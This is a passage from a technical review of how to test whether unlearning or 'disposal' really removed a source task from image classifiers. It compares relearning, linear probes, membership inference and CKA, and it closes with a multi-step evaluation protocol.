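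The training recipe matters too. Koh and colleagues usually relearned with 30 passes over the data and a starting learning rate of 0.01. When TinyImageNet was the source, they instead used the disposal settings, including a learning rate of 0.05. In that experiment, gradient collision beat raised cross-entropy on the source task by only 0.80 points, compared with 17.35 in the main experiment. The datasets also differ, so the recipe may not be the cause, but a higher learning rate could help an attacker escape weights that gradient collision had made hard to train.

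### Transfer to new tasks

Tests on new tasks use labeled images from a dataset other than the source. They measure how useful the features are in general but can miss knowledge that is useful only for the source classes.

Kim, Cha and Kim (2025), in *Are We Truly Forgetting?*, ran such tests at a much larger scale. They trained ResNet-50, a 50-layer image network, on ImageNet's 1.28 million images and used nine methods to make it forget 100 random classes out of 1,000. They then tested the features on other datasets without further training, predicting each test image's class by a vote among the five labeled images with the most similar features.

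On a collection of 200 bird species, the original network scored 43.4 percent and a network retrained without the 100 forgotten classes scored 36.9 percent, so those classes contributed 6.5 points. Pseudo-labeling, which trains the network to label each forgotten image as its most likely remaining class, reduced accuracy on the forgotten classes to 1.0 percent and kept 76.9 percent on the others. By these two scores the method succeeded almost perfectly, but the network still scored 43.3 percent on birds, so nearly all of the 6.5-point contribution remained. Another method, DUCK, which moves the features of forgotten images towards the nearest wrong class, scored 39.0 percent on birds, so it removed about two thirds of the contribution.

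Poor transfer can also be a sign of damage to the network. Gradient ascent lowered accuracy on birds to 10.4 percent, but it also lowered test accuracy to 11.3 percent on the 900 classes the network should have kept.

Forgetting can also do less obvious damage by destroying features that a network never trained on the removed data would have. In *Do Unlearning Algorithms Learn the Right Features?*, Dolgova, Sanyal and Stich (2026) removed a fifth of CIFAR-100, one class from each of its 20 broad categories, and then trained a new head to recognize 102 kinds of flower. The head reached 89.71 percent accuracy with the original network's features and 90.29 percent with those of a network retrained without the removed classes, but only 75.46 percent after random-label forgetting.

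A company protecting its dataset might welcome this loss, but an owner who wants to remove one dangerous ability would not.

### Linear probes

A linear probe is a new linear head that the tester trains with labeled source images on the network's frozen features. Probing is harder to obstruct than fine-tuning because the tester can use a solver that finds the best head even when gradient descent would be slow.

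Gao and colleagues showed that forgetting a class often changes little except the last layer. During random-label forgetting, the network's own accuracy on the forgotten class fell to almost zero in the first few steps, while a new probe's accuracy hardly changed. They also probed networks that had never been trained on the forgotten classes. The table gives the probes' accuracy on those classes, in percent. The last column is for raised cross-entropy combined with a retaining loss.

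| Forgotten classes | Original | Retrained | Random labels | Raised cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 10, CIFAR-10 | 94.02 | 77.35 | 92.49 | 67.09 |
| 3 of 10, CIFAR-10 | 94.00 | 67.33 | 90.25 | 73.91 |
| 1 of 100, CIFAR-100 | 75.00 | 85.20 | 79.00 | 67.20 |
| 10 of 100, CIFAR-100 | 75.90 | 60.94 | 72.08 | 62.32 |
| 1 of 200, TinyImageNet | 60.80 | 46.40 | 58.00 | 58.00 |
| 20 of 200, TinyImageNet | 66.08 | 30.36 | 57.82 | 54.68 |

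The features that the retrained networks learned from other classes were good enough to identify the missing ones. In the third row, the probe did better on the retrained network than on the original. A probe accuracy of 67 percent on a forgotten class is therefore not evidence that the network retains any information from its images.

On each dataset, the retrained network's probe accuracy fell when more classes were missing, since it had fewer similar classes to learn from. With 20 classes of TinyImageNet removed, probe accuracy was 27 points higher after random-label forgetting than after retraining. A target-only model has seen none of the source classes, so its baseline probe accuracy should usually be lower still. A probe should therefore distinguish real forgetting from damage to the output head more clearly than it does in class unlearning.

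In *Do Vision Models Truly Forget?*, Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) define the forgetting gap as the probe accuracy of the unlearned model minus that of a retrained one. They studied models split between several organizations, where any organization that receives features from another can train a probe on them. Across seven datasets and seven unlearning methods, the gap was as large as 15.4 points. The probes predicted only whether an example belonged to the forgotten set. Such probes detect knowledge of a category much better than memories of single examples. Accuracy exceeded 96 percent on several datasets when the forgotten set was a whole class, but was about 50 percent, the same as guessing, when it was a random sample of the training data.

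Linear probes can miss information that a nonlinear classifier would recover. *Forgotten but Recognizable* (2026) compared linear probes with small neural networks trained on the same features, and the neural networks recovered more of the forgotten classes for three unlearning methods. A low linear score is therefore only a lower limit on what remains. Probes can also miss information in earlier layers. Bhattacharjee and colleagues could still find the backdoor pattern below the layer they had edited, and they recommend probing every layer.

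They also recommend retraining several networks with different random seeds and checking whether the unlearned network's probe score falls within their range. A score above the range suggests the network still has hidden knowledge, and a score below it suggests the method erased more than retraining would. *Forgotten but Recognizable* treats scores below the retrained model's as an improvement, and its own method, ERASE, keeps new probes' scores near zero on the forgotten classes. Such low scores suit a company protecting its dataset, but they could also reveal that someone had removed something.

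To keep the head from drifting away from the features, Gao and colleagues fixed its weights for each class to the average features of that class, then tested this change with probes. When they used random labels to forget ten CIFAR-100 classes, the change raised the network's own accuracy on those classes from 0.00 to 54.40 percent but lowered the probe's accuracy from 72.08 to 66.44 percent. The change looks like a failure by output accuracy, but the features held less information about the forgotten classes.

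### Membership inference

A simple membership inference attack computes the loss on each source image and predicts that images with a low loss were in the training set. Other attacks use the gradients, the features, or the amount of change an image needs before the network mislabels it.

In Koh and colleagues' main experiment, the four attacks ranked the unlearned networks in the same order as relearning accuracy did. However, the attack averages for these networks were all within two points of each other, while the networks' relearning accuracies differed by as much as 17 points. The gradient collision network's attack average was slightly below the 50.59 percent for the target-only model, which had never seen CIFAR-100. By this test, the gradient collision network had forgotten everything, but it still had a 16-point head start in relearning.

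Membership attacks rely on differences in how a network responds to training images and test images. If the network's features separate leopards from trucks equally well in both sets, the attack has no difference to detect, but a competitor can still use those features. Membership attacks are therefore least able to detect knowledge that generalizes, which is the knowledge a company most wants to remove.

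An attack that trains a classifier on a network's internal features and gradients distinguished the networks better. It scored 56.93 percent after forgetting by raised cross-entropy but 50.52 percent after gradient collision. Some training images had evidently left traces in the first network's internal features or gradients. Another attack, which used the outputs of the last two layers, scored only 51.65 percent on the transfer-learned network before any forgetting, so a result near 50 percent from it can't show whether unlearning worked. A tester should first check that each attack works on the transfer-learned model.

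Kim and colleagues found the same weakness at ImageNet scale. Their membership inference attack classified 98 percent of the forgotten images as unseen after gradient ascent, which had ruined the network, and 99 percent after pseudo-labeling, which had hardly changed the network's features. Membership inference is still the right test when the concern is the privacy of people whose pictures were in the source dataset.

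### Comparing features with a reference model

Another kind of test needs no labels. The tester runs the same images through two networks and measures how similarly the networks arrange them. The usual measure is centered kernel alignment (CKA). If the rows of $X$ and $Y$ hold the two networks' features for the same images, with the average subtracted, the linear version is

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\|Y^\top X\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F\,\|Y^\top Y\|_F},$$

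where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. With one feature in each network, this is the squared correlation between the two features. It stays the same if a network rotates its features or multiplies them all by a constant, since neither change affects what a new head could learn.

Kim and colleagues compared each unlearned network's features with those of the original and retrained networks. All nine methods left the features closer to the original network's than to the retrained network's, including methods whose accuracies almost matched the retrained network's. On one dataset of everyday objects, the similarity to the retrained network was 89.8 percent for the original network and 91.6 percent after pseudo-labeling. In one setting, this comparison and the five-neighbor test together took 38 seconds, while measuring the accuracies on ImageNet took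 1,002 seconds.

When Kim and colleagues removed 100 random classes, the original and retrained networks were already very similar, so there was little room to see progress. They therefore also removed the ImageNet classes most similar to those in the test dataset, so that no close substitutes remained. As they increased the number of these classes from 100 to 300, pseudo-labeling and DUCK kept good accuracy scores, but their features matched the retrained model's less and less. Removing a whole source task is a larger change still, so accuracy comparisons are likely to miss even larger differences in features.

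CKA gives little weight to features that vary little. If a network has two uncorrelated features, and one has ten times the standard deviation of the other, deleting the smaller feature leaves a CKA of 0.99995 between the original and the edited network. This is true even if only the deleted feature distinguished roses from tulips. A high CKA therefore doesn't rule out that the network has lost information, and the score alone can't identify what was lost.

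Dolgova and colleagues' measure keeps track of separate features. They trained 20 networks of each kind with different seeds and found the main directions in which each network's features vary. They grouped directions that respond to the same images, and counted each group as one feature. For each feature $t$ of the retrained networks, with strength $w_t$, they looked for the best match in the unlearned networks. The penalty $d_t$ is 0 for a good match and 1 for none, and the total discrepancy is

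$$D = \sqrt{\frac{\sum_t (w_t d_t)^2}{\sum_t w_t^2}}.$$

If the retrained networks have two features with strengths 3 and 1, the measure is 0.32 when the unlearned networks lack the weaker feature and 0.95 when they lack the stronger one. Swapping the two groups of networks instead measures features that the unlearned networks have and the retrained ones lack.

None of the eight methods tested came close to the retrained networks' features on the forgotten data. Some stayed near the original network, and others moved far from it but in a different direction from the retrained networks. Movement away from the original is therefore not a reliable sign of progress. In a constructed example, retraining after deleting an arbitrarily small part of the data can provably learn a feature that the original network never had.

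When new heads were trained on the retained images and half of the forgotten ones, networks with a larger mismatch generally ended up farther from the retrained network's accuracy on the forgotten classes. Some relearned those classes better than the retrained network did, and others relearned them worse. For one method, SalUn, inserting the missing features and removing the extra ones recovered most of the accuracy lost on flowers and pet breeds and brought relearning closer to the retrained network's. Inserting random features did not have the same effect on flowers and pet breeds.

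They also explain why two networks with identical outputs can behave differently after more training. Let $\phi_i$ be the features of image $i$ and $g_i$ the slope of its loss with respect to the outputs. One step of training the head on image $i$ changes the outputs for image $j$ by

$$-\eta\,(\phi_i^\top \phi_j)\,g_i.$$

If the two networks have identical outputs, $g_i$ is the same in both, but the inner product of the features can differ. As with the gradients in the gradient collision loss, an inner product of zero means a step on one image has no effect on the other.

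Choosing a reference model is harder when forgetting a source task, because the features of a model trained only on the target task support too little target accuracy. A one-directional measure could help by checking whether each feature of the transfer-learned model still has a match in the model after disposal. Features that respond to target images should have a match, and those that respond only to source images should not.

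### Recovery without source images

A network may be able to recover the source task without seeing any source image. Dehghani, Piantanida and Shateri (2026), in *Source-Free Class Relearning*, tested this for single classes with only the unlearned network and the name of the forgotten class:

1. Generate random vectors of the same length as the network's features, and let the head classify them.
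2. For each remaining class, keep the vectors that the head assigns to it most confidently, with that label.
3. Take the vectors it assigns least confidently, which lie near the boundaries between classes, and label them as the forgotten class.
4. Train only the head on both groups.

The random vectors don't resemble real features, but they can still move the boundaries in a useful direction. After a method called DELETE had removed one CIFAR-10 class, the network's accuracy on that class's test images was zero. This retraining raised it to 95.19 percent, averaged over the ten classes, while accuracy on the other nine fell from 94.97 to 90.82 percent.

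The same procedure recovered 32.72 percent from networks retrained without the class. These networks still placed its images in a region between the known classes, which the new head could assign to the missing class. Dehghani and colleagues therefore subtract the retrained network's result for the same class. After this subtraction, some methods look as good as retraining. For example, the procedure recovered 33.18 percent after unlearning with SCRUB, which trains a student network to give different outputs from the original network on forgotten images.

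The score for each result is the harmonic mean of the gain on the forgotten class and the share of retained accuracy that survives. If the forgotten class gains 50 points and the others lose 2, the score is $2 \times 0.50 \times 0.98 / (0.50 + 0.98) = 0.66$. The score penalizes losses in retained accuracy only lightly. One network scored 0.95 even though it had lost about nine points on the other classes.

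This test is less useful for a whole source task because, like Devalapally and colleagues' relabeling, it relies on remaining classes in the same head, and a source head has none left once the whole task is forgotten. It also became unreliable when several classes were missing. With DELETE, the score was 0 for five forgotten CIFAR-100 classes and 0.28 for ten. Dehghani and colleagues attribute this partly to the difficulty of matching vectors to classes.

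Ordinary training on retained data is a more realistic threat. In *From Dormant to Deleted*, Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025) unlearned selected training images in image classifiers, which reduced accuracy on those images to about 50 percent. They then fine-tuned the classifiers on only the retain set, which contained none of the forgotten images, and accuracy on those images rose to nearly 100 percent. This happened with a wide variety of unlearning methods, but not with models retrained from scratch.

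Two properties of the weights predicted how well an unlearned network would resist relearning: the distance between the original and unlearned weights, and whether the loss stays low along the straight line between them. A consistently low loss suggests that both networks lie in the same valley of the loss. Siddiqui and colleagues used these properties to design methods that resist relearning better. Both are easy to measure after unlearning, because the owner has the transfer-learned model to compare against.

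Further training on the retained data, which here are the target images, might restore features that disposal had suppressed, although these images train a different head and can't repair the source head directly. A customer could cause this unintentionally by fine-tuning the released network on more pictures of the target classes. An owner can test for this by training the unlearned network further on target images alone and then repeating the relearning test. If relearning accuracy rises clearly more than it does for a target-only model given the same extra training, some of the source knowledge was only dormant.

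### Features that serve both tasks

A network that does well on a related target task will have some source ability, which even a perfect test would detect. Cheng and colleagues made a network forget aquarium fish but keep other fish. When they retrained without the aquarium fish images, accuracy on those images was often still fairly high, because the network had learned what it needed from the other fish.

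Being good at CIFAR-10 helps a network learn CIFAR-100. To measure how much, one could train a network on CIFAR-10 alone, using more images, until it reaches about 71 percent accuracy, and then run the relearning test on it. If it reached 35 percent on CIFAR-100, about 7 of the 16 points of head start that remain after gradient collision would come from being good at CIFAR-10. A better method might remove only the other 9 or so. An owner with 500 target images can't train this network, but a benchmark result for a similar pair of tasks would give a rough idea of how much of the head start a method could remove.

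### A protocol

The following procedure combines the tests for an owner who wants to know whether disposal worked:

1. Train the baselines: a target-only model, the transfer-learned model, and if possible a network trained without source data to the same target accuracy as the unlearned one. Include an untrained network as well.
2. Set the strength of each forgetting method so that all the unlearned networks have about the same target accuracy. Use validation images for this and keep the test images for the final result.
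3. Choose at least three relearning tasks: part of the source dataset, a task similar to the target, and a task unlike either. Run the source test again after some further training on target images alone.
4. Use several amounts of relearning data, for example 1, 3, 10, 30 and 100 percent, and give every network the same images.
5. For each network and each amount of data, try several learning rates, at least two optimizers, and both short and long training. Choose the best by validation accuracy. The baselines must get the same search, or the comparison favors whichever network suits the default settings.
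6. Train linear probes on several layers. Add membership attacks if the source data contain personal information.
7. Repeat everything from pre-training onwards with at least five random seeds, and give the spread.
8. State the computation used for disposal and for relearning.

The relearning runs take little compute when the images are small. In Koh and colleagues' main experiment, each run made 30 passes over a tenth of CIFAR-100, processing 150,000 images in total, so 30 runs process as many images as one disposal.

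The results are easiest to compare as the share of the gap that disposal closed:

$$S = \frac{\mathrm{Acc}_{re}(\theta_{tl}) - \mathrm{Acc}_{re}(\theta_u)}{\mathrm{Acc}_{re}(\theta_{tl}) - \mathrm{Acc}_{re}(\theta_{tgt})}.$$

At a share of 0 percent, the unlearned network is as good a starting point as the transfer-learned model, and at 100 percent it is no better than the target-only model. A negative share means disposal made the network more useful to a competitor. A similar calculation gives the share of the target gain that the network kept. The percentages for Koh and colleagues' main experiment are as follows.

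| Forgetting loss | Target gain kept | Gap closed on CIFAR-100 | Gap closed on STL-10 | Gap closed on house numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random labels | 95 | 35 | 13 | −13 |
| Uniform outputs | 101 | 32 | 5 | −25 |
| Raised cross-entropy | 101 | 18 | 0 | −30 |
| Gradient collision | 94 | 61 | 32 | 20 |

The share of the gap closed should be read alongside the share of the target gain kept. Distillation into an untrained network closed 113 percent of the gap on house numbers but kept only 11 percent of the target gain.

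Shares also magnify random variation, especially when the gap between the two baselines is small. Koh and colleagues don't report the spread of their relearning accuracies. If each accuracy varied by one point between runs, the 61 percent for gradient collision would have a standard error of about 3 percentage points, and the 32 percent on STL-10 about 5. When the relearning data are so plentiful that the two baselines are nearly equal, the denominator approaches zero and the share becomes meaningless, so the owner should report the plain accuracies.

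An owner who wants to prevent reuse should judge a method by its lowest share on any task, because a competitor can choose the task on which the network helps most. Averaging the shares over tasks would hide that lowest share.
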